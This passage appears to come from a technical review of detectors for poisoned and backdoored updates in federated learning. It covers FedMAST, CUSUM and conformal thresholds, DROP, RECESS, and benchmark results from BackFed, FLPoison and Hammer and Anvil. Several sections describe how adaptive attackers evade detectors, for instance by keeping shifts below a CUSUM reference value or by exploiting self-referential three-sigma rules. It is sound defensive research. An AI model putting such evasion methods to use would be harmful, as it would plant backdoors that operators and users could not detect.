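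The main tests ran for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, with labels split moderately unevenly across 100 clients (α = 0.9). The server drew ten clients each round, of which one to four were malicious. It started with statistics from 50 attack-free rounds. The attack success rates are averages over the last 100 rounds.

| Attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
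| Constrain-and-scale, which limits how far a poisoned update deviates | 96.5% | 16.3% | 2.6% |
| Neurotoxin | 100% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| BC-Layers, which poisons only the layers a backdoor needs | 100% | 15.4% | 1.0% |
| LGA, which aligns each layer with honest updates | 92.3% | 23.8% | 1.6% |
| Trigger split among clients | 100% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 3DFed, which coordinates attackers and adds decoys | 100% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
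| CovertLayers, designed against FedMAST | 100% | 14.7% | 1.0% |

FedMAST did better than FLAME on both kinds of error. Subramanian and colleagues tested both methods against three ordinary attacks. In those tests, FLAME wrongly rejected 18 to 26 per cent of honest updates, and attack success rates were still 85 to 95 per cent.

CovertLayers simulates an adaptive attacker. It starts from BC-Layers and trains five proxy models to estimate what honest updates look like. It blends the poisoned layers with the honest average, adds noise to the other layers, and moves the update's direction and length towards those of honest updates. If the backdoor becomes too weak, it relaxes these constraints in stages. The attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time against plain averaging and 26.2 per cent against FLAME.

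This test is weaker evidence than the perfect detection rate suggests. The attacker doesn't know the server's thresholds, its stored history or the other clients' current updates. The disguise also had almost no effect. CovertLayers exceeded each of the first three thresholds in at least 99.8 per cent of cases, about as often as the undisguised BC-Layers. LGA, which wasn't designed against FedMAST, evaded those thresholds at least 98 per cent of the time, and only the drift score caught it reliably. When the researchers removed that score in a separate run, the detection rate fell from 99.7 to 29.6 per cent. They leave attackers who target the drift score to future work.

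### Who the false alarms fall on

Across the six ordinary attacks, five of the 100 data partitions (each client's fixed share of the data) accounted for a third of all false positives. The server rejected honest updates from these five 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 9.6 per cent for the other 95, a rate calculated from the published shares. Picking the five worst partitions after seeing the results exaggerates the difference, but chance alone would raise their rate to only about 20 per cent.

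Suppose these five clients supply 5 per cent of honest updates. After the rejections, they supply only about 1.8 per cent of the accepted ones, so their influence on the model falls by nearly two-thirds. A person with an unusual accent or an uncommon skin condition could therefore contribute data for months and get a model that has hardly learned from it. In suspicious rounds, taking the median also reduces the influence of unusual values in the accepted updates. FedMAST used the median in 56 to 100 per cent of the rounds with attackers.

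Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this harm. In another run with very uneven data, the server rejected five clients 83 per cent of the time, while overall accuracy fell only from 95.74 per cent before the attack to 95.26 per cent at the end. If the whole drop came from a group with 5 per cent of the test cases, that group's accuracy would have fallen by 9.6 points. Each client had set aside a fifth of its data for testing, so the experimenters could have measured accuracy for the rejected clients, but they report only accuracy on the common test set.

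The five clients in that run also had ordinary mixes of labels. Their most common class made up 43.3 per cent of their data, compared with 45.9 per cent across all clients. Subramanian and colleagues don't identify what set them apart. A server therefore has to record each client's rejections under a stable pseudonym to find the people its detector harms, because it can't find them by looking for unusual label counts.

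For these clients, a flag is also very weak evidence of malice. With a detection rate of 90 per cent, it multiplies the odds that the client is malicious by only 0.9/0.692, or 1.3, instead of 6.7.

### The trap in the three-sigma rule

The simplest threshold is the mean of the scores plus a multiple λ of their standard deviation. With λ = 3, about 0.13 per cent of normally distributed scores lie above it. But if the server computes the mean and standard deviation from the scores it is testing, an extreme score raises both. Among n scores, none can exceed the mean by more than

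(n − 1)/√n

sample standard deviations. For ten scores the limit is 2.85, so a three-sigma rule can never raise an alarm, however blatant the attack.

For example, suppose nine honest clients score 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker scores 10. The mean is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 2.85, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is 10.4, and the attacker falls below it. If the attacker scored 1,000 instead, the threshold would rise above 1,000.

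Several attackers make one another even harder to detect. If k of the n scores are malicious, the server can flag all of them only if λ is below √((n − k)(n − 1)/(kn)).

| Malicious clients among ten | Highest λ that can flag them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.16 |

This limit helps explain a result in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, whose method Han and colleagues published at a 2026 workshop as CustodianFL. The method's first stage is the cosine check described earlier, which uses the previous global model and the client's own previous accepted model as references. If any similarity is below a threshold, usually 0.5, the second stage removes every client whose distance from the global model exceeds the mean by more than λ standard deviations. Otherwise the server keeps every update, which avoids the usual drawbacks of filtering.

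Han and colleagues tested values of λ from 0.5 to 3 with four of ten clients malicious. A value of 0.5 worked best, and they used it in most later experiments. Four extreme scores raise the mean well above the honest clients' scores, so even this low threshold needn't flag any honest clients. The detector made no errors against one attack, which submitted random weights. But if an honest client triggers the second stage when nobody is attacking, and the scores are normally distributed, about 31 per cent of clients will score above the threshold.

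The paper gives an upper bound on the false-positive rate:

P(false flag) ≤ exp(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π))

At λ = 3 the bound is 0.15 per cent, but at λ = 0.5 it is 70 per cent, which guarantees very little. The bound applies to one client in one round and requires honest scores to follow a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. The server doesn't know either value and must estimate both from scores that may include attackers'. The paper justifies the assumption of normality with the central limit theorem, especially for 30 or more clients, but that theorem concerns sums and averages. Adding clients doesn't change the distribution of a single client's score, and a group of clients with unusual data can still produce a long tail.

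### Medians, quantiles and conformal calibration

A median-based rule avoids the trap. The server sets the threshold at

median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

where MAD is the median absolute deviation and the factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when scores are normal. In the example with nine honest clients and an attacker at 10, the median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1, so the threshold is 1.44. The rule flags the attacker and nobody else, and would do the same if the attacker scored 1,000.

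FedMAST uses this rule for its round and pair scores and a variant for its history score. The 0.13 per cent false-positive rate for normally distributed scores doesn't apply to them, because each score is the largest of several deviations and so tends to have a long upper tail. Even if the scores were normal, a spread estimated from only ten of them would typically be wrong by about a third. Requiring two of the three scores to exceed their thresholds reduces false alarms less than it would if the scores were independent, because FedMAST computes all three from the same 22 features. If three independent tests each had a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, at least two would give false positives together 2.8 per cent of the time.

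Setting a threshold at a quantile requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but the server has to take the quantile from the right scores. FedMAST's drift threshold is the 85th percentile of the clients' current scores, so about 15 per cent of clients with enough history exceed it even when nobody attacks, unless the percentile falls below a fixed minimum. Because the score is a running average, the same clients will often exceed the threshold in successive rounds, which may partly explain why false positives were so concentrated.

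The server can set a threshold from clean rounds by collecting scores from honest clients and using a high one. This doesn't force it to flag a fixed share of clients. If the threshold is the second highest of 200 scores, an honest client exceeds it about 1 per cent of the time on average. The rate in a particular deployment could easily be 0.3 or 1.7 per cent, because it depends on the two highest scores. Ten scores from each of 20 clients are less informative than one score from each of 200.

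Conformal calibration makes the same idea exact for small samples. For a new score, the server computes

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) / (m + 1)

and flags the client if p is no more than the chosen false-positive rate. With 99 clean scores, two of them at least as high as the new one, p is 3/100, or 3 per cent. The guarantee holds whatever the distribution, provided that the new honest score is exchangeable with the clean ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. FedRR's ranks rely on the same property among clients in a single round.

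This guarantee is undermined if honest scores drift or the calibration data is poisoned, as is a CUSUM baseline. Even without these problems, the guarantee is only an average over clients, and a few may have a much higher false-alarm rate. Calibrating separately for each client would solve this, but a 1 per cent level requires at least 99 clean scores from that client, and in FedMAST's tests each client appeared only about 20 times.

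The whole-run target of 1 in 390,000 would require about 390,000 clean scores. Most servers won't have that many, so they can't rely on a single-round threshold for decisions with lasting consequences.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The more a mistaken response costs, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

| Response | What is lost if the alarm is false | Evidence that can justify it |
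|---|---|---|
| Drop one update | One contribution | One flag |
| Lower the client's weight | Part of its later contributions | Several flags |
| Exclude the client for a time | All its contributions in that period | A persistent change from the client's own baseline |
| Ban the client | Everything it would have contributed | Evidence of another kind, such as an inspection of its data or software |
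| Return to an earlier model | Everyone's work since then | Strong evidence that the model is poisoned, with an estimate of when it began |

Dropping an update can be reasonable even if most flags are wrong. In the example with 10 attackers among 1,000 clients, the server loses 13.5 per cent of the honest updates in a round and blocks 90 per cent of the poisoned ones. But if it drops the same clients' updates in every round, it effectively bans them without anyone having decided to. The server should count rejections for each client and review clients with high totals.

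### Penalty scores

*DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) adds up each client's flags over rounds. It clusters each round's models into exactly two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious. It adds a penalty p to the total of each client in that group and subtracts a reward r from the totals of the others, without letting any total fall below zero. This is in effect a CUSUM chart whose input is a flag instead of a score. Like two-means, the clustering produces a suspicious group even when nobody attacks.

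A client's total rises by p each time it is flagged and falls by r, but not below zero, each time it isn't. The total therefore tends to rise if the client is flagged in more than r/(p + r) of its rounds, which is 50 per cent when p = r = 1. With those values, an honest client flagged 13.5 per cent of the time would have a total above zero only about 16 per cent of the time. A client flagged 69.2 per cent of the time would gain an average of 0.38 per appearance and reach an exclusion limit of 5 after about 13 appearances.

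The choice of p and r matters as much as the limit. With p = 3 and r = 1, the client flagged 13.5 per cent of the time would have a positive total 47 per cent of the time. The text of *DROP* excludes clients with any positive total from the average and makes a permanent ban optional, but its algorithm excludes clients only when their total is above a threshold. An implementer has to choose between the two rules.

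Syros and colleagues tested the clustering and penalties alone, then with a third step in which the server trains a replacement model to imitate the accepted clients' outputs on artificial pictures. The server uses a small clean data set to start the picture generator. The test used 50 clients with identically distributed CIFAR-10 data, and 20 per cent of the clients were malicious. The middle columns show the attack success rate when malicious clients poisoned different shares of their data.

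| Defence | 1.25% poisoned | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85.5% | 96.6% | 98.4% | 87.6% |
| Clustering and penalties | 91.3% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 87.3% |
| All three steps | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 76.1% |

The penalties didn't help when there was little poison, probably because the clustering no longer distinguished the attackers, so adding up its flags produced no evidence against them. The third step stopped the backdoor but lowered accuracy by more than 11 points even without an attack. It also depended on clients having similar data. With a slightly uneven split (α = 100) and 1.25 per cent poison, the attack succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time against all three steps. The main results don't include a false-positive rate for clients, so they don't show how many honest clients received penalties.

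### Trust scores

RECESS, the method of Yan and colleagues, actively tests clients by sending each one a slightly altered copy of its own last update as if it were the aggregated update. An honest client's next update should keep a similar direction, while that of an attacker who calculates poisoned updates from other clients' updates should change direction more sharply. Each client starts with a trust score of 1 and loses 0.1 times a measure of how abnormal its response was. The server weights each client in proportion to the exponential of its trust score and excludes it when the score reaches zero.

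Lowering a client's score from 1 to just above zero reduces its weight only to 37 per cent (1/e) of a fully trusted client's. An update that the attacker multiplies by ten would still count 3.7 times as much as an ordinary one. The scaling attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 100 per cent of the time against RECESS with weighted averaging, but never when the server used a median instead. A server that lowers weights therefore also needs to limit the size of updates. Excluding clients whose score reaches zero would help, but the published algorithm leaves that step out.

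Clients regain trust slowly, for example after ten good rounds in a row, so that attackers can't quickly regain influence by behaving well. This makes it harder for honest clients that are often flagged by mistake to recover trust. A client flagged in 1 per cent of rounds has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds without a flag. That chance falls to 23 per cent for a client flagged in 13.5 per cent of rounds, and to less than 1 in 100,000 for one flagged in 69.2 per cent.

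Yan and colleagues designed RECESS to protect honest outliers, and some of the accuracy results are encouraging. On FEMNIST, whose clients are real writers, the model reached 80.2 per cent accuracy with RECESS under a Min-Max attack by someone who knew the honest updates. It reached 69.2 per cent with divide-and-conquer under the same attack, and 82.4 per cent with plain averaging and no attack. However, these average accuracies don't give the false-positive rate for unusual writers.

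### Exclusion

Repeated flags from the same detector on the same client are not independent. If an honest client's data triggered the first flag, the same data will probably trigger the next two. If the flags were independent, they would soon justify excluding the client. With one client in 100 malicious and each flag multiplying the odds by 6.7, the probability that a flagged client is malicious would rise to 6 per cent after one flag, 31 per cent after two and 75 per cent after three.

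Further evidence should come from a different source. The server can check whether the client's behaviour has changed from its baseline, ask the client to screen its data on the device, or test the combined model with and without the client's updates. A hospital can inspect its labels and software and then rejoin, but the owner of a phone usually can't, so an exclusion that expires is safer than a ban. Bans also do little against an attacker who can return under a new identity, and the FedMAST tests don't cover this case.

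### Returning to an earlier model

Excluding an attacker doesn't remove the poison already in the model, and any detector that accumulates evidence raises its alarm only after several poisoned updates have entered the average. Some damage fades when honest training continues, as it did in the label-flipping experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues, but the Neurotoxin attack is designed to make a backdoor persist after the attacker leaves.

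The server can deal with this by saving the model after every round and restoring a version from before the attack. A CUSUM chart can be used to estimate when the attack began, since the last round with a total of zero probably came just before it. In the worked example in the CUSUM section, the alarm came in round 10 and the total was last zero in round 4. The server would restore the model saved after round 4, exclude the suspect and repeat six rounds. Saving 50 versions of a 10 MB model takes only 500 MB.

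Subtracting the suspect's past updates from the current model takes less computation but is less reliable. It removes the direct effect of those updates, but not their indirect effect on the updates of honest clients who trained on the poisoned model. The server would also have to store individual updates, which weakens privacy.

Rollback can discard a lot of honest clients' work. With 100 separate CUSUM charts at the settings given earlier, a false alarm occurs about every nine rounds, so a server that went back ten rounds each time would make no progress. An attacker could also trigger alarms to stall training. The server should therefore confirm an alarm on separate test data before it restores an old model, and it can delay releasing the current model until then. If the test data can't reveal the suspected backdoor, a strong alarm may still justify a rollback before release, because repeating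 a few rounds takes limited extra training.

### What a test report must contain

Before trusting a detector, an operator should look for the following in the report of its tests:

- The detection rate and false-positive rate for each attack, with the number of updates and separate training runs behind them.
- The false-positive rate in complete runs without attackers, and the share of honest clients flagged at least once.
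- The false-positive rates of the most frequently flagged clients, and the model's accuracy on those clients' own data.
- The share of malicious clients in the tests, and the share of flags that would be right at the share expected in use.
- How the data differed between clients, including at least one data set divided by real users.
- How the testers set the thresholds, how many clean scores this took, and whether they used the attacks they later reported.
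- The results of each response to an alarm, compared with plain averaging and a simple robust rule.
- A test against an attacker who knows the scores and thresholds, with evidence that the attack actually lowered those scores.

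## How detectors fare against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows something about the detector and shapes contributions to pass it. Honest updates vary, so any usable detector has to accept a range of them, and it also accepts a poisoned update that falls inside that range.

### The room that honest variation leaves

Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and poisoning raises a score by a fixed amount. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the best possible test of the score has the following detection rates.

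| Shift in the score | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |

However many scores a detector combines, its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and poisoned updates. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.

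An update that passes detection may still be harmless, but attackers can do damage by all pushing in the same direction every round, because their pushes add up while honest deviations partly cancel. Suppose 16 honest clients and four attackers send updates that all lie at distance 1 from the usual honest average. Together, the attackers move the combined update by 4/20 = 0.2 per round. The honest deviations point in independent random directions and also move it by about √16/20 = 0.2. After 200 rounds, the attackers' pushes add up to 40, but the honest deviations add up to only about 0.2 × √200 = 2.8. The real gap is smaller, because honest training partly corrects changes that make the model worse at its ordinary task. It corrects a backdoor less, because a backdoor doesn't change how the model handles ordinary inputs.

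Detectors have to accept a wider range of updates when clients' data differ. A server willing to flag 1 per cent of honest clients sets its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so if the standard deviation triples, the distance from the mean to the threshold triples too. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in FLPoison, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. They tested Min-Max, an attack that keeps poisoned updates within the spread of honest ones. On MNIST, with one training step per round, average accuracy across the defences was 87.2 per cent when clients had similar data and 27.6 per cent with an uneven split (α = 0.5), compared with 96.9 and 93.7 per cent without an attack. On CIFAR-10, with several steps per round, accuracy under Min-Max was 73.9 per cent with similar data and 71.7 per cent with uneven data, so a wider range doesn't always lead to much damage.

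### Staying below a CUSUM chart's reference value

A CUSUM chart subtracts its reference value k from each score before adding it to a running total, so if a shift is smaller than k, the total doesn't drift upward and crosses the threshold only by chance. The table uses Siegmund's approximation with k = 0.5 and the two thresholds used earlier, h = 5 for a single client and h = 9.6 for a server monitoring 100 clients.

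| Shift per round | Mean rounds to an alarm, h = 5 | Mean rounds to an alarm, h = 9.6 | Sum of shifts over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 938 | 95,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 415 | 17,000 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 142 | 1,700 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 270 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 116 | 100 |

An attacker who holds the shift at 0.25 has about a 75 per cent chance of triggering the stricter chart within 200 rounds, but only about an 11 per cent chance of triggering the looser one.

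Whether a sum of 50 can do harm depends on how many clients attack. In an average of 100 clients, one attacker moves the model by 50/100 = 0.5 honest standard deviations over the whole run. Ordinary noise moves it about √200/√100 = 1.4 along the same direction, so a lone attacker achieves little. Ten such attackers move it by 5, more than three times the noise.

The chart also sets a firm ceiling. Because the total never falls below the running sum of Z − k, the scores of a client that avoids an alarm for T rounds must add up to less than

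kT + h

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, CUSUM limits even a perfectly informed attacker to a total undetected deviation of 105 over 200 rounds. This is about a sixth of the 614 that a single-round test with a threshold of 3.07 would allow.

These figures assume that the score measures movement in the direction of the attack. If the server instead charts the squared distance of an update with a million parameters, an attacker who shifts the score by 0.25 can push the update in one direction by about 19 standard deviations of honest updates. Over 200 rounds, a lone attacker among 100 clients could move the model by about 38 of these standard deviations, compared with 1.4 from noise. Choosing a better score can therefore matter far more than tuning k.

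FedRR's published tests don't include an attacker who deliberately stays below k, but *BackFed* provides indirect evidence that spreading an attack over many rounds works. On CIFAR-10, when attackers sent enlarged updates in a single round, the trimmed mean reduced the success rate of a fixed-patch backdoor to 0.8 per cent. When they sent ordinary-sized poisoned updates whenever the server picked them over 300 rounds, the backdoor worked 82.6 per cent of the time. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that, for models that learn from a stream of data, an early attack phase that left accuracy intact made one later poisoned batch much more damaging.

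### When one client lies to a shared chart

Attackers can also defeat a sequential test by causing alarms instead of avoiding them. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2013) analysed a network of sensors that watch the same environment. An event changes all their signals at once, and a control centre runs one CUSUM chart on their combined reports. If every sensor is honest, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the mean time between false alarms.

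One compromised sensor can destroy this advantage by reporting a strong signal all the time. The chart then rises even when nothing has happened. The operator has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms rare, and the delay now grows in proportion to the time between them. The formulas of Bayraktar and Lai imply that the worst-case delay is at least

N / (3N − 2)

times the mean time between false alarms. For ten sensors the factor is 0.36. An operator who wants 938 rounds between false alarms would have to accept a worst-case delay of at least 335 rounds.

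Their remedy gives each sensor its own chart and ignores the first alarm. A single compromised sensor can raise only one alarm, so the control centre waits for an alarm from a second sensor before acting. The detection delay again grows logarithmically. Splitting the sensors into three groups and waiting for alarms from two of them is faster, because each group's chart combines signals from several sensors.

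The theorem only partly applies to federated training. An event in the sensor network changes every honest signal, whereas a poisoning client mainly changes its own updates. If the server keeps a chart for each client, waiting for a second alarm would miss a lone attacker, and a client that drives up its own chart only exposes itself. The theorem does apply when clients report on something they share, such as the combined model's errors in BaFFLe, where requiring five votes out of ten gives similar protection. A single chart on the aggregated update lacks this protection, so one client could trigger repeated rollbacks.

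### What the attacker knows

Experiments differ greatly in how much the attacker knows. The attacker in *BackFed* controls some clients but knows nothing about the others or the server's rule. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) varies the attacker's knowledge of both. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows the rule and its parameters and sees every honest update before sending its own.

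| Knowledge | Where experiments assume it | How an attacker could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attacker's own clients and data | *BackFed*; label flipping and simple backdoors in FLPoison | By taking over a few devices |
| The type of detector | FedMAST's adaptive test | From a publication or open-source code |
| The detector's parameters | Attacks that Yang and colleagues tailored to a clipping rule | From a leak, an insider or unchanged default settings |
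| The honest updates | Min-Max in FLPoison; some attacks by Yang and colleagues; all adaptive attacks by Fenaux and colleagues | By breaking into the server or many honest clients |

Knowledge doesn't always increase in this order. Min-Max uses the honest updates but needs no information about the detector.

The last grade is unrealistic for most phone fleets, since a client normally receives only the shared model. An attacker with several clients can still estimate honest updates by training on those clients' clean data, and Yang and colleagues used such estimates in some of their attacks. The estimate is most accurate when all clients have similar data. Uneven data widen the range of updates a detector accepts, but also make the limits of that range harder for an outsider to estimate. Every client receives the new model each round, so attackers at any grade can test whether their backdoor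 works and adjust.

### Detectors against attackers with little knowledge

Many detectors fail even at the lowest grade. The main CIFAR-10 test in *BackFed* had 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server drew ten clients per round. Labels were unevenly split (α = 0.5). The attacks began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The rare-input attack uses unusual natural pictures instead of a patch, while A3FL and IBA adjust the trigger to suit the current model.

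| Detector | Fixed patch | Patch split among clients | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 58.2% | – / 37.8% | – / 46.6% | – / 96.9% | – / 100% |
| FLAME | 11.5% / 84.2% | 35.6% / 49.6% | 7.0% / 58.0% | 10.3% / 99.6% | 11.1% / 100% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% / 68.2% | 16.6% / 24.3% | 7.7% / 49.7% | 2.7% / 96.9% | 1.2% / 100% |
| RFLBAT (PCA and k-means) | 36.2% / 39.0% | 37.9% / 16.7% | 37.1% / 46.9% | 36.3% / 93.8% | 35.2% / 100% |
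| FLDetector | 20.0% / 51.9% | 20.0% / 30.4% | 20.0% / 41.9% | 20.0% / 93.5% | 20.0% / 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% / 81.6% | 100% / 2.1% | 99.2% / 24.4% | 93.5% / 17.2% | 99.3% / 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% / 12.2% | 83.7% / 3.4% | 83.5% / 35.4% | 84.5% / 60.5% | 81.8% / 100% |

FLAME made the fixed-patch attack more successful than it was with no defence. Rounds with any attackers contain an average of 1.5 among their ten clients, so about 15 per cent of updates flagged at random would be poisoned. Only 4.1 per cent of the updates FLAME flagged were. Together with the detection rate, this implies that FLAME rejected about four clients per round, nearly all of them honest, which gave the remaining attackers more weight in the average.

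BackdoorIndicator's high detection rates are equally misleading. Between 11 and 14 per cent of the updates it flagged were poisoned, about the same share as if it had flagged every update. Multi-Krum has the best results, but the benchmark gives it the number of attackers in each round, which a real server wouldn't have. FLDetector's figures are identical for all five attacks. They are consistent with flagging the same five clients each time, two of them malicious. Its designers had every client take part in every round, but in the benchmark each client takes part in about one round in ten.

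IBA succeeds every time, even when the detector catches more than 80 per cent of poisoned updates. Its trigger exploits weaknesses that the honestly trained model already has, so it worked on up to 60 per cent of test pictures before any poisoning began, and no filter on updates can remove that part of the attack.

### Detectors in FLPoison

FLPoison includes divide-and-conquer, which uses the top principal component, as well as Auror and FLAME, which use clustering. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that try to damage the whole model. "Uneven" again means α = 0.5.

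| Defence | One step per round, similar data | One step, uneven | Several steps, similar data | Several steps, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 75.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Auror | 65.9% | 28.7% | 67.5% | 61.2% |
| FLAME | 74.6% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 68.0% |

With one local training step per round and uneven data, divide-and-conquer and FLAME were barely better than plain averaging, and Auror was much worse. Some of that loss came from the uneven data itself, since average accuracy across the defences was 74.7 per cent with similar data and 63.0 per cent with uneven data when nobody attacked. Taking several steps per round helped all three detectors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer local training averages out small deviations between honest clients and makes large malicious ones easier to notice.

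Against label flips and backdoors on CIFAR-10, the mean attack success rate was 57.9 per cent with plain averaging, 26.5 per cent with Auror, 17.9 per cent with FLAME and 17.6 per cent with divide-and-conquer. On MNIST, the rate with divide-and-conquer was much higher, at 53.2 per cent. Success rates also varied widely between attacks. Across all defences on CIFAR-10, a simple patch backdoor succeeded 74.2 per cent of the time, a split trigger 63.3 per cent, Neurotoxin 25.5 per cent and label flipping 9.1 per cent.

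FLAME's result is far better in FLPoison than in BackFed. The two benchmarks differ in several ways, including how many clients take part. In FLPoison, every client participates in every round, so the share of attackers stays constant and a clustering method never has to handle a round that happens to include unusually many of them. FLPoison doesn't report false-positive rates, so it is unclear how many honest clients the detectors rejected.

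### Hammer and Anvil

Yang and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that optimised attacks could defeat FLAME, FLDetector and two other recent defences. The attack on FLDetector worked without details of the detector or access to the honest updates. Fenaux and colleagues also proposed a general reason why such defences fail and a way to combine the defences.

The argument starts from δ, the expected distance between the average honest update and the average poisoned one. Outlier detection and robust aggregation stop attacks with a large δ, either because the updates stand out or because their influence is limited. Fine-tuning, in which the server briefly retrains the combined model on clean data, removes backdoors with a small δ, because they have changed the model only slightly. An attack succeeds if its δ is small enough to get past the first defence and large enough to survive fine-tuning.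 For example, if the first defence stops everything with a δ above 4 and fine-tuning removes everything below 3, an attack at 3.5 survives both. If fine-tuning removed everything below 5, no attack would survive. The paper conjectures that some pairs of defences stop attacks at every value of δ.

One study designed adaptive attacks against 13 defences and tested seven of those defences on CIFAR-10, with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The attacks broke all seven. One malicious client was enough to defeat Krum, clipping and fine-tuning, with attack success rates of 97, 90 and 87 per cent respectively. FLAME and two versions of median-of-means, which takes the median of several group averages, failed with two malicious clients. Multi-Metrics, which combines three measures of distance, failed with four. With eight malicious clients, every attack succeeded at least 98 per cent of the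 time.

The six untested defences include BART-FL, which combines PCA with k-means. The researchers expect it to fail because it relies on principles similar to those of Krum and Multi-Metrics.

They then combined each filter with fine-tuning. The last two columns are for eight malicious clients in the rows marked "more than 8", and for the number of malicious clients that broke the combination in the other rows.

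| Filter | Attackers needed, filter alone | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success, with fine-tuning | Accuracy, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Median-of-means, repeated | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

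The first three improve greatly, but "undefeated" in the paper appears to mean that the attack worked less than half the time. A backdoor that works on a third of triggered pictures could still be useful to an attacker. Most ordinary attacks succeeded only 3 to 4 per cent of the time against the same combinations. Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy. With eight attackers, FLAME's accuracy was 80.1 per cent alone and 74.9 per cent in combination.

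The three combinations were also effective on MNIST and on unevenly split CIFAR-10 data, where attack success ranged from 11.7 to 37.9 per cent. Uneven data didn't consistently favour the attacker. The number of malicious clients needed to break FLAME on its own rose from two to four, but the number needed to break Multi-Metrics fell from four to two.

Fine-tuning requires clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. The main tests used 2,000 pictures, or 4 per cent of the training data, which is slightly less than the average client held. A consortium of hospitals could assemble such a set, but the operator of a private keyboard model would find it harder. *BackFed* rules out clean server data, arguing that it contradicts the privacy promise of federated learning. The three successful combinations also need access to individual updates. Clipping can work under secure aggregation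 if clients prove the length of their updates, but clipping combined with fine-tuning failed when there were four attackers.

The paper's theory is less well supported than its measurements. It assumes that distance determines whether an attack survives, but two updates at the same distance can point in different directions and plant backdoors of different durability. The paper also argues that an attack that is optimal against the filter is optimal against the filter with fine-tuning, but it doesn't prove that its attacks are optimal against the filters. An attacker who also planned for the fine-tuning might therefore do better than the attacks used to test the combinations.

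### How far the defenders' replies hold

Defenders can fairly object that almost no attacker will ever see all the honest updates. An attack that succeeds with that knowledge shows that a defence lacks a guarantee, but the same attack might fail in practice. Fenaux and colleagues reply that security should rest on worst-case assumptions, as in cryptography, because a defence that withstands an all-knowing attacker also withstands weaker ones. The objection would be stronger if detectors reliably stopped weak attackers, but *BackFed* shows that several don't.

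A better argument for detection is that attackers who hide can do less damage. Across the defences in FLPoison, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.2 per cent without an attack, 65.7 per cent under Min-Max, which stays within the range of honest updates, and 50.3 per cent when attackers submitted random noise. The argument is weaker for backdoors, which need only a small change to the model, and it fails where honest updates vary widely, as in the uneven MNIST test.

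An operator can keep thresholds secret or vary the features from round to round, which forces the attacker to leave a safety margin. Secrecy helps only until someone leaks the settings, and the attack on FLDetector by Yang and colleagues didn't need them. Adding more tests also limits what an attacker can do undetected, but each one adds false alarms.

The evidence that a detector resists attack usually comes from its own designers, who have little reason to look for an attack that would break it. In FedMAST's adaptive test, for instance, the disguise barely lowered the scores it was meant to reduce. Yang and colleagues also show how much the choice of attack matters. An approach adapted from an earlier untargeted attack failed completely against FLAME and FLDetector, while their own targeted attacks succeeded.

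Detectors have often done much worse in other researchers' tests than in their designers' own. FLAME's designers reported an attack success rate of zero on CIFAR-10, but *BackFed* measured 84.2 per cent for the fixed patch. FLDetector's designers reported detection rates of 64 to 89 per cent for backdoors on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, but the benchmark measured 20 per cent. Differences in participation and data explain some of these gaps, but an operator's conditions will also differ from the designers'. The three combinations that survived adaptive attacks in *Hammer and Anvil* also need outside tests, because the same researchers proposed the combinations and designed the attacks.
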